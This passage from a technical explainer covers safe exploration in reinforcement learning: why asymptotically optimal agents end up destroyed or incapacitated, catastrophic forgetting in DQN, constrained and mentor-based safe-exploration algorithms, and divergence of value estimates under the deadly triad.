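3. Destruction is accessible infinitely often. This means that some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and that a fixed computable policy, followed from there for a fixed number of steps, would destroy the agent with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

Under these premises, the agent gets destroyed with probability 1. If only the first two hold, with probability 1 the agent either gets destroyed or reaches a point after which destruction is no longer accessible. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

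### Why the agent has to try everything

The argument depends mainly on a lemma called "Try Everything". For any computable policy, any recognisable situation that recurs forever, and any number of steps $m$, the agent will follow that policy for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

A milder corridor illustrates the proof. Suppose Jump drops the learner into the pit one time in ten and otherwise lands it safely back in cell 1. Suppose also that the learner has to allow for rewards of up to 11, so staying in cell 5 has a scaled value of $10/11$, or about 0.91. The learner passes through cell 1 repeatedly. It jumps there three times, lands safely each time, and never jumps again.

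A second environment could behave like this corridor until the fourth jump from cell 1, and give a reward of 11 at every step from that jump on. A short program can simulate it, so it is computable, and the learner must be asymptotically optimal there too. Until the learner makes the fourth jump, its history and behaviour are the same in both environments. If it never makes that jump, its value in the second environment stays at or below 0.91, although jumping would give it a value of 1. This contradicts the first premise. So the learner must jump a fourth time, and the same argument then applies to the fifth jump and every later one.

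The lemma extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent follows the first $m-1$ steps of a plan infinitely often, then it is infinitely often one step away from completing the plan. Some computable environment gives the maximum reward forever after that last step, so the agent must eventually take it.

Each jump leaves a 90 per cent chance of survival, so the chance of surviving $n$ jumps is $0.9^n$. This falls below 1 per cent after 44 jumps and goes to zero as $n$ grows.

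Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for *weakly* asymptotically optimal agents, whose gap only has to vanish on average over time. This result requires the danger to be accessible in a positive share of all steps, rather than just infinitely often. It covers agents that explore to gain information and a version of Thompson sampling for general environments.

### How much depends on each premise

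In the imagined environment, Jump behaves differently the fourth time, which a learner that knew it was in an ordinary MDP could rule out. That knowledge wouldn't help in the original corridor. Until the learner has tried Jump in a cell, its data fit an ordinary MDP in which Jump leads to maximum reward, so a learner that is asymptotically optimal in all finite MDPs has to try it too, and the first try is fatal. Cohen and colleagues use the wider class because they don't think the real world is a fully observed MDP with finitely many states.

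A designer can choose not to require asymptotic optimality. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out forever. But giving up asymptotic optimality isn't enough for safety. The last step of the proof requires only that the learner try dangerous actions infinitely often, so a learner with a small constant chance of acting at random runs the same risk without being optimal in any sense.

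The No Heaven premise fails in the corridor if 10 is known to be the highest possible reward. A learner in cell 5 can then stop exploring, because exploring cannot lead to a higher reward. The learner that favoured Advance survived this way, but it had to reach cell 5 first. Cohen and colleagues add that their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this premise, because those agents explore everything.

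The premise about accessibility is more restrictive than it looks, since the danger must stay above a fixed level. Suppose the designer makes Jump safer after every use, so that the $n$th jump is fatal with probability $1/(n+1)^2$. The chance of surviving every jump is then

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\right) = \frac12$$

Half of all learners keep jumping forever and survive. Destruction has become inaccessible to them by the definition above, so they count as incapacitated even though they can still do everything they could before. Cohen and colleagues defend the word "incapacitated" by arguing that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. The mathematics establishes only the weaker claim that the event happens or becomes inaccessible.

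### An agent that rationally stops exploring

A Bayesian agent weighs the possible gain from exploring against the possible loss, so it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other action either gives 0 forever or gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability $\frac{1}{2}$ to the reward staying 0 forever and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each finite $i$.

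At the start, the uncertain action has a 1 in 4 chance of paying already. Trying it once and then acting on the result has a scaled value of

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0. The probability of "forever" is now at least 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent is right to stop, given what it believes. If the action starts paying at step 1,000, the agent will never find out and will earn half of what it could, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments, can stop exploring in the same way.

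The risky action in this example loses only half a unit per try. A Bayesian agent has an even stronger reason to avoid a risky action if it can't undo the result. Suppose a learner in cell 5, where staying is worth 100, thinks that Jump leads either to the pit or to a room that gives a reward of 20 at every step. The room would make Jump worth 180, so the learner should jump only if it gives the room a probability above 100/180, or about 56 per cent. If the pit instead had a door straight back to cell 5, the learner could return and use what it had learned, so a failed jump would still be worth 81 and a probability of about 19 per cent would be enough.

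This caution is only as good as the prior. A learner that starts out 60 per cent sure of the room will jump.

### Resets, prior knowledge and finite runs

A reset in effect gives the pit an exit, so an agent that jumps in loses at most the rest of one episode. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most theory of online reinforcement learning relies on such resets or assumes that no action has irreversible effects. *When to Ask for Help* points out that autonomous learners without automatic resets need active monitoring, because they make little progress once they are stuck.

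Prior knowledge works by ruling out the imagined environments. A learner that knows Jump leads to the pit has no reason to test it, and the proof no longer applies because the learner doesn't have to do well in a world where Jump leads to Heaven. But the knowledge has to cover every fatal action. Knowing about Jump in cell 1 doesn't protect a learner in cell 2 unless it also knows that Jump has the same effect in both cells.

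The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time and gives no rate. A learner that makes dangerous tries infinitely often could make them only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It would then make six in the first million steps, and if each were fatal one time in ten, it would have a 53 per cent chance of surviving them all. The risk in a finite training run depends on how many dangerous tries the learner makes and how dangerous each one is, and the theorem gives neither number. Heaven or Hell is more relevant to finite runs, because its harm comes with the first action and its bound holds for every $T$.

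Cohen and colleagues also showed in a simulation that agents can be destroyed early. They placed agents in a grid of 100 squares, each with a 1 in 5 chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Squares with positive rewards were at least five moves from the start. Over 20 runs, the three kinds of asymptotically optimal agent explored until they fell into traps, even though their prior made an unexplored square as likely to be a trap as to be empty. Traps were common in this grid, so the simulation doesn't indicate how quickly agents would be destroyed in other environments.

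### Forgetting a catastrophe

After avoiding a dangerous state for a while, a learner that uses a neural network can also return to it. Avoiding a catastrophe makes examples of it rare in the training data. Because all the network's estimates share parameters, updates for other states can then gradually overwrite what the network had learned about the catastrophe. This can't happen with a table, which stores each estimate separately.

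Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated this with DQN, then a leading method. In their test problem, Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each step moves the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward is the current position, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the episode ends. A simple solution is to go right below some threshold and left above it.

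DQN quickly learned a good policy, but as training continued it collapsed into always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 steps. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. Its examples of danger are kept permanently and make up half of its training data. The learner multiplies the estimated probability by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from its Q-learning target. With $\lambda = 40$ and a warning distance of five steps, every learner with this "intrinsic fear" stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Training DQN more often on its past catastrophes did not help. On Cart-Pole, a warning of five steps sometimes came too late to save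 the pole, so they used 20 steps there.

They prove that the penalty lowers average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger with probability at most $\varepsilon$. For $\lambda = 40$, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 2.5 per cent, since average reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway. The penalty can't prevent the first catastrophe, because the second network needs examples of catastrophes to learn from.

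The collapse could in principle have had another cause, such as leftover random actions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, separated the two in the video game Pong. They declared it a catastrophe for the paddle to come near the bottom of the screen and gave a penalty larger than any score the agent could earn. They also blocked the fatal moves and counted how often a trained policy-gradient agent attempted them:

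| Policy | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the policy's probabilities | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3.

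These experiments used small networks and the algorithms of their time, so the rates don't carry over to later systems. But forgetting requires only shared parameters and data that no longer include the catastrophe. In Pong or Adventure Seeker, a learner that forgets can use the next episode to relearn how to avoid the catastrophe. If it trained with resets and then kept learning without them, forgetting once could trap it permanently.

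## Methods for exploring without irreversible mistakes

In Heaven or Hell, no learner can be sure of choosing well, because it cannot tell which action is fatal. Methods for safe exploration address this by giving the learner some knowledge in advance, ranging from a rough belief about which moves it can undo to a mentor who will show it what to do.

### Keeping a way back

R-MAX and UCRL2 can explore freely only if the agent can return from wherever it ends up. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a condition on the policy. As in posterior sampling, the learner starts with a belief about which MDP it is in. It also allows for an operator who may recall it to its home state $s_0$, with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if some return policy $\pi_r$ would then get the agent home with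 probability at least $\delta$. The learner looks for the best such policy:

$$\max_{\pi_o,\,\pi_r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \xi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(\pi_r \text{ leads from } s_T \text{ to } s_0\big) \ge \delta$$

Here $\xi$ is an exploration bonus, such as the one in R-MAX, and $T$ is the time of the recall. The probability covers the learner's uncertainty about the MDP as well as chance events.

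Suppose a learner in cell 1 of the corridor thinks Jump leads to the pit with probability $p$ and otherwise does no harm. If it jumps at once and takes no other risks, its chance of getting home is $1-0.9p$, because the recall comes before the jump with probability 0.1. A safety level of 0.98 therefore allows the jump only if $p$ is at most about 0.022.

The same return policy has to work in every MDP the learner considers possible. Suppose Jump led to a room with two doors, one back to the corridor and one into the pit, and the learner couldn't tell them apart. A way back would certainly exist, but any fixed return policy would work only half the time.

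Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely. They use a stricter condition that is easier to check, which replaces the belief with a single MDP that has the average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty wherever the learner is uncertain. Suppose the only way home is up a step that is too high to climb with probability 1 in 5. The true chance of return is 0.8. The average MDP gives every attempt a fresh 80 per cent chance, so an agent that kept trying would always get home, although in reality the step's height doesn't change between attempts. The penalty corrects for this by subtracting $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ per attempt. The agent makes 1.25 attempts on average, so the estimated chance of return is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. This overstates the risk of not returning by a factor of two, as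 Moldovan and Abbeel also found in their experiments.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, divided into squares of 20 m. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. It could measure nearby heights from a distance. The experiment scored each explorer by how much it reduced the entropy (the uncertainty) of its height map in 15,000 steps:

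| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted explorer soon got stuck in a crater, so the rover learned more than twice as much under even the strictest of these requirements. A version that applied the 0.98 requirement to the average transition probabilities, without the penalty, did as badly as the unrestricted one. These scores measure only learning, not how often a rover would get stranded at each level.

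The requirement also applies to each plan separately. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the agent's current position as its new home, so small risks can add up. A learner that took a new 2 per cent risk on 35 occasions would have about an even chance of getting stranded. The method also depends on learning about a place before entering it. This is possible for a rover that can look over the edge of a crater, but a learner in the corridor can find out about Jump only by trying it.

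### A limit on cost

Being able to return is one definition of safety. A more common approach adds a second signal to the MDP, a cost $c(s,a)$, and limits its expected total. This makes the problem a constrained MDP:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost of a policy and $d$ is the limit. Keeping cost separate from reward means that no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the limit.

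However, the limit applies to the average cost. If falling into the pit costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, a limit of 0.1 allows a policy that falls in on one run in ten. When harm is irreversible, the designer has to set the limit close to zero or forbid certain states. A policy that never enters a costly state meets any limit on expected cost.

Solving a constrained MDP gives a safe final policy, but the learner can still exceed the cost limit while learning. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and raises the weight whenever the learner exceeds the limit. The learner may have to fall into the pit several times before the weight is high enough. Safe exploration requires $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ of every episode $n$, including the first. The learner can't guarantee this from the cost signal alone, because it sees the cost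 of an action only after taking it.

### Pessimism about danger and optimism about information

A learner can predict costs in advance if it has a model of the dynamics with reliable error bands, like the one in NEORL. If $\mu_n$ is the model's best prediction and $\sigma_n$ its uncertainty, the learner treats any dynamics $f$ as plausible when

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

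where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the band. The model is calibrated if, with high probability, the true dynamics always lie within the bands.

In a continuous version of the corridor, a pit begins at the 5 m mark and a cart stands at 4 m. A push of strength $u$ moves the cart between $0.8u$ and $1.2u$ metres. A pessimistic learner assumes the cart will move the full $1.2u$ metres, so it never pushes harder than 0.83. Among the permitted pushes, it prefers the strong ones because their outcomes are the most uncertain, so it learns the most from them. If one such push narrows the range to between $0.95u$ and $1.05u$, the learner can then push from 4 m with a strength of up to 0.95, so exploring safely has expanded the set of actions it knows to be safe.

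*ACTSAFE* (2024), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, turns this idea into a two-stage algorithm. In the first stage, the learner considers only policies that stay within the cost limit under all plausible dynamics, and picks the one that passes through the most uncertain states. In the second, it maximises reward under the same restriction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm is guaranteed to run only policies that meet the cost limit and, after finitely many episodes, to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one it could safely have reached. The bound on the number of episodes grows with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

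This guarantee assumes that the dynamics and costs are smooth, with known bounds, and that the learner starts with at least one safe policy. In tests on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe ran for ten episodes without incurring any cost. An explorer with no safety constraint and a version of ActSafe without the pessimism both incurred costs, but both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe.

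The tests from camera images were less strict. For the first 200,000 steps, under 5 per cent of its data, the learner faced no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that it violated the limit much less than earlier methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. Such a warm-up is reasonable in a supervised setting, but it means the learner got part of its calibrated model through the kind of behaviour that safe exploration is supposed to avoid.

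Finding the worst plausible dynamics is usually intractable, so practical versions of ActSafe approximate it and lose the guarantee. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a finite number of samples instead. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ random versions of the dynamics from its prior, trims each one to fit the error bands, and requires a policy to meet a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. If $M$ is large enough, at least one sample is probably close to the truth. The number that the proof needs is

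$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - e^{-k(B^2/2 + \phi)}\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of state dimensions, $B$ bounds how far the true dynamics lie from the prior guess, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness gets stricter. With $k=4$, $B=2$, $\phi=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 1.5 billion samples. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

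SBSRL maximises reward from the start, but only over policies that would collect at least a set amount of information. Exploration ends when no safe policy meets this requirement. On the pendulum task, SBSRL reached the best policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

On the pendulum and the cart, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the optimal reward, while a version that checked only the average dynamics broke the limit. Vignola and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres. They measured cost as the energy lost in collisions. The neural-network version started from recorded drives of the real car, and over three training runs it improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit.

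ActSafe and SBSRL both rely on a reset after every episode. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes the resets and requires the learner to obey its constraints at every step instead of on average. But it assumes a known set of safe states, where a known controller can keep the system within the set forever and the learner can get from any state in the set to any other.

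Every plan has to return to this set under all plausible dynamics and reach a poorly understood state under at least one. The learner may not reach that state, since it doesn't know the true dynamics. If the system follows the plan, it arrives somewhere informative, but a large enough deviation from the plan also provides evidence about the dynamics. The learner must always have a guaranteed route back but doesn't have to take it, so it can replan as soon as it has new data.

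Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never breaks a constraint and exploration ends after a finite time with a nearly optimal policy. The proof needs a hard bound on the noise, and the noise limits how accurate the result can be. The time bound can grow exponentially with the planning horizon if small differences between states grow over time. In simulations of a drone in disturbed air and of a racing car, regret was about a tenth that of a learner that explored first and optimised later. They report that this didn't compromise safety.

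### A safe policy to fall back on

A complete safe policy, even a poor one, can serve as a fallback during exploration as well as a starting point. Wendl, As and colleagues use one this way in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026). Before each action the learner proposes, their algorithm SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the safe policy from then on. If the sum is below the limit, the learner goes ahead; otherwise, the safe policy takes over. With a limit of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, SOOPER would accept an action with an estimated further cost of 0.5 but not one with 0.7.

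The learner plans inside its own model, in which an episode ends whenever the safe policy would take over. The reward at that point is a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. The learner therefore favours routes that never trigger the handover only if they are better than handing over. As the model improves, the cost estimates become less pessimistic and the safe policy takes over less often.

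Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the cost limit and total regret over $N$ episodes grows more slowly than $N$. ActSafe's guarantee, by contrast, allows arbitrarily poor reward during the exploration stage. Their proof relies on the strict assumption that the safe policy stays within the limit even though it randomly takes every available action with some probability. In the corridor with a pit, such a policy would sometimes jump, so it could not meet a limit of zero.

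In five simulated tasks where the safe policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training. Its reward at least matched that of every other method that did so. In five training runs on a real race car, its final reward was roughly twice that of the policy it started from, and it never exceeded the limit.

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, blend the two policies instead of switching between them. Their method, RL-AR, is meant for cases such as drug dosing, where records of other patients give an approximate model but the first mistake on a new patient already matters. A controller that plans with the approximate model proposes a safe action $a_{\text{safe}}$, the learner proposes $a_{\text{learn}}$, and the system takes

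$$a = w(s)\,a_{\text{safe}} + (1 - w(s))\,a_{\text{learn}}$$

The weight $w(s)$ starts close to 1 everywhere and falls in states where the learner estimates that its own action is better. This regularises the policy towards a reference policy, with a strength that depends on the state. On average, the blended action minimises its squared distance from the learner's action plus $w/(1-w)$ times its squared distance from the safe action. With a weight of 0.9, the safe action therefore counts nine times as much as the learner's. The reference stays fixed during training, whereas a KL constraint between successive policies keeps each policy close to the one before.

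Tian and colleagues report that RL-AR stayed safe during training even when parameters of the approximate model were off by more than 60 per cent, and that its final return was competitive with that of learners that ignored safety. Their theorems bound how far the expected return can fall below that of the safe controller, but they don't bound the chance of a safety violation. The bound on return is also loose. With five states, a discount factor of 0.9 and all other constants equal to 1, it is uninformative unless $w$ exceeds 0.96.

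Blending can also be dangerous. If the safe controller would steer left around an obstacle and the learner would steer right, an equal mixture would drive into it. Another problem is that $w$ depends on estimated Q-values rather than visit counts. Tian and colleagues argue that $w$ should stay high in unfamiliar states because frequently visited states dominate the updates. But a neural network's estimates share parameters, so $w$ may fall in unfamiliar states anyway.

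### Asking a mentor

All these methods need knowledge about the environment before learning starts. A mentor can supply it when the learner needs it.

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated, propose an agent called Mentee that gives up asymptotic optimality. It explores only by letting a mentor act, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its performance is guaranteed to eventually become at least as good as the mentor's would be from the same position, provided that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities it considers. An agent that only has to match a mentor who never jumps has no reason to test Jump, so the proof that it must try everything no longer applies.

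In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee earned more reward than the asymptotically optimal agents and the mentor. But its guarantee only concerns reward in the limit and doesn't rule out an early disaster. Between handovers to the mentor, Mentee acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, gives a stronger result. In any MDP, including those with traps, its algorithm's regret against the mentor and number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of steps. In Heaven or Hell, the learner asks on the first step and copies the answer. Later it asks when it meets a state unlike any it has answers for, so the share of steps on which it needs help goes to zero.

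Besides a mentor, this requires that advice for one state be nearly as good in similar states, and that the mentor's policy come from a class simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without the assumption about the policy class, a learner in general either keeps asking for help on a fixed share of all steps or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

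The theorem concerns how the number of requests grows, and requests can take a long time to become rare. If their number grew like $T^{0.9}$, for example, the learner would still make about 250,000 requests in the first million steps.

### Whether the assumed knowledge begs the question

One could object that these methods assume what the learner was supposed to find out, and the researchers largely concede that they do. Vignola and colleagues call safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed, and As and colleagues call it unrealistic.

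But a learner can avoid disaster while knowing much less than the full MDP. Suppose a learner in the corridor with a pit knows only that it must never choose Jump, and not where the other actions lead or what rewards they give. R-MAX can then explore the remaining actions as if the pit weren't there, and it finds the reward of 10 on step 20 even in the unlucky order of testing. The safe policy "always choose Return" contains even less information, because it doesn't indicate that the far end of the corridor is worth visiting. A learner can often realistically get this kind of knowledge from a simulator, old records or a cautious operator.

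A more serious problem is that the learner may be unable to check its prior knowledge safely. Suppose the last half metre of the track is icy, so that a push there carries the cart much further. If the smoothness assumption rules out ice, the error bands will exclude the true dynamics, and the cart may slide into the pit after a push that the model certified as safe. Data from the dry part of the track may not reveal the mistake. The probability $1-\delta$ in the theorems accounts for unlucky data, but it holds only if the assumptions are true. The neural-network versions have weaker theoretical support, because nobody has proved that their error bands are calibrated.

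Smoothness doesn't help with Jump in the original corridor, because a learner can't try part of a jump the way it can gradually approach the edge of a pit. Without a mentor or an explicit prohibition, it can avoid the risk only by refusing to try the action.

### What the learner gives up

The guarantees compare the final policy with different standards:

| Method | Standard for the final policy |
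|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | None, since the algorithm may explore suboptimally |
| ActSafe | Best policy reachable by expanding the initial safe set |
| SBSRL | Best policy connected to the initial ones through safe policies, with a margin below the cost limit |
| Prajapat and colleagues | Best connected safe policy over a finite horizon, with a margin |
| SOOPER | Best policy that stays strictly below the cost limit |
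| RL-AR | Unrestricted optimum, if the learner's own policy converges to it |
| Mentee; Plaut and colleagues | The mentor |

A learner limited to connected policies can miss out on a lot of reward. Suppose the pit on the track is one metre wide and the reward lies on the far side. Gentle pushes stop short of the pit and very strong ones clear it, but everything in between ends in the pit. A learner that expands its set of safe policies step by step never gets across, even though a safe policy with a high reward exists. The guarantees for ActSafe, SBSRL and the method of Prajapat and colleagues still hold in this case, because they exclude the policies that clear the pit.

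The margins reduce the reward by less. Suppose Jump leads to the pit one time in ten and otherwise to a room with a high reward. A limit of 0.1 on the chance of falling in allows the agent to jump on every run, while a limit of 0.09 allows it to jump on only nine runs in ten.

When the learner has a mentor, the loss depends on the mentor's policy. A mentor who always chooses Return earns 2 per step, so a learner could meet the guarantee without ever finding the reward of 10.

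## Value estimates that grow without bound

A learner can also fail because its value estimates go wrong, even if it never takes a dangerous action. Q-learning's estimates stay bounded when they are stored in a table, but this is no longer guaranteed when states share parameters, as they must in any problem too large for a table.

### Function approximation

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that computes a value from a description of the state. In the simplest version each state has a list of numbers called features, and the estimate is a weighted sum of them:

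$$V_w(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

The learner adjusts only the weights $w_i$. A neural network works similarly, except that it also learns its features. In the corridor, the cell number could be the only feature, so the estimate for cell $s$ is $w \times s$. One weight then replaces five table entries, and any update to it in cell 1 also changes the estimate for cell 5.

Suppose for simplicity that the learner only wants to know the value of one fixed policy. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this with the Q-learning update minus the maximum. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the learner sets

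$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s) \,\right]\phi(s)$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the target and the current estimate. Multiplying it by $\phi(s)$ changes each weight in proportion to its influence on that estimate. The update treats the target as fixed, although the target depends on the same weights.

### Two states and one weight

In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a small example in which this goes wrong. In a version of it, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. The states have features 1 and 2, so their estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. Both true values are 0, and setting $w = 0$ represents them exactly.

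Let the discount factor be 0.99 and the step size 0.1, and suppose the learner trains only on the transition out of state 1:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

The estimate for state 1 is $w$ and its target is $1.98w$. The learner raises $w$ to close the gap, but this raises the target by almost twice as much. After 100 updates $w$ has grown by a factor of about 11,500, and it never stops growing. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

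A learner that follows the process itself, and so has on-policy data, passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2. There the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - 2w) \times 2 = 0.996\,w$$

It takes 24 such updates to undo one update of state 1, but on-policy data supply enough of them that $w$ shrinks to 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) points out that updating both states equally often isn't enough if the discount factor is high. Adding the two changes gives $(2\gamma - 1) - 4(1-\gamma) = 6\gamma - 5$, so here $w$ grows whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6.

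Resets can make the estimates diverge again. If the learner returned to state 1 every 10 steps and kept bootstrapping from state 2 at the end of each episode, $w$ would grow by about 6 per cent per episode. With episodes of 100 steps, it would shrink by about a quarter per episode.

Estimates can diverge in the same way in the corridor. With the cell number as the only feature, cells 1 and 2 have estimates $w$ and $2w$, and advancing from cell 1 gives a reward of 0. A learner that starts at $w = 1$ and keeps replaying that transition multiplies $w$ by 1.08 each time. After 39 updates, its estimate for cell 5 exceeds 100, the highest value any policy can have. If the learner instead advances at every step and trains on the resulting transitions, it ends up in cell 5 and $w$ converges to 20. Convergence doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, however. The estimate for cell 5 is then correct,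 but the estimate for cell 1 is 20 when the true value is 65.61.

### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three cures the two-state example:

- With a table, the estimate for state 1 moves to 0.99 times the estimate for state 2 and stops there.
- Without bootstrapping, the learner uses the total reward it actually observes as its target. This is 0, so each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9.
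- With on-policy data, the updates in state 2 outweigh those in state 1.

The last of these cures works for any linear formula, provided the data match how often the process visits each state in the long run. Under that condition, a Bellman backup followed by the best linear fit shrinks errors by the discount factor, as an exact backup does (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*). The cure doesn't work in general for neural networks. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stability into an off-policy part and a nonlinear part. The nonlinear part is zero for a linear formula, but for a network it can cause instability even with on-policy data.

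Estimates can grow without bound even when the formula is less crude than the two-state one, as Leemon Baird's 1995 example shows. Five outer states all lead to a sixth, which leads to itself, and every reward is 0. The estimate for outer state $i$ is $w_0 + 2w_i$ and the estimate for the sixth is $2w_0 + w_6$. With seven weights for six states, the formula can represent any values. Yet if the learner updates all six states equally often with a discount factor of 0.99, the weights grow without bound. When the sixth state has the highest estimate, the updates to the five outer states all increase the shared weight $w_0$. The update to the sixth reduces it only slightly, because the error there is only 1 per cent of the estimate.

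Baird's remedy, the residual gradient, accounts for the moving target by minimising the squared gap between estimate and target while letting both change. In the two-state example this multiplies $w$ by 0.904 per update, so $w$ converges. Random transitions, however, introduce a bias. If a state leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 20, with no reward or discounting, its correct value is 10, but the squared gap is 100 for either outcome. The learner can reduce this gap by wrongly making the two next-state estimates more alike. To avoid this bias, it needs two independent samples of the next state or a separate correction. Two samples are easy to get from a simulator but not from direct interaction. Kang nevertheless recommends a corrected version of this approach for learning from fixed data, because it avoids the triad.

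### How often deep Q-learning diverged in practice

DQN has all three ingredients of the triad, yet it learned to play many Atari games. To find out how often divergence happens, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, for a total of about 57,000 runs. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They used the term *soft divergence* for estimates that exceeded this limit.

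No run produced estimates that grew until the numbers overflowed. Soft divergence, however, occurred in 61 per cent of the runs with plain Q-learning, which bootstraps from the network it is training. Estimates often climbed above a million and then fell back below 100. Three settings changed how often this happened under plain Q-learning:

| Change | Soft divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|
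| Observe 10 rewards before bootstrapping, instead of 1 | 94% | 21% |
| Replay transitions with large errors far more often | 52% | 77% |
| Use a larger network | 53% | 67% |

The triad predicts the first two results, since observing more rewards reduces bootstrapping and favouring some transitions makes the data more off-policy. The third went against the hypothesis that a larger network would behave more like a table. Larger networks played better despite their less realistic estimates.

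Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the recovery in the two-state example by adding a second adjustable number $u$, so that the estimates are $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. The estimates first grow as if diverging, then return to 0. This is probably because a larger $u$ brings the ratio of the two estimates closer to 1, which removes the cause of the growth.

Runs with soft divergence tended to play poorly, but some with estimates of around 1,000 still played reasonably well, presumably because the estimates ranked the actions correctly. These results date from 2018 and cover small networks trained for a fairly short time, so the percentages don't carry over to later systems. They do show that the triad often caused bad estimates at the time but rarely, if ever, unbounded ones.

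### Target networks

DQN itself guards against divergence by computing its targets with a target network, which is a frozen copy of the network being trained. It refreshes the copy only occasionally, every 2,500 steps in these experiments, so an update can't immediately change its own target.

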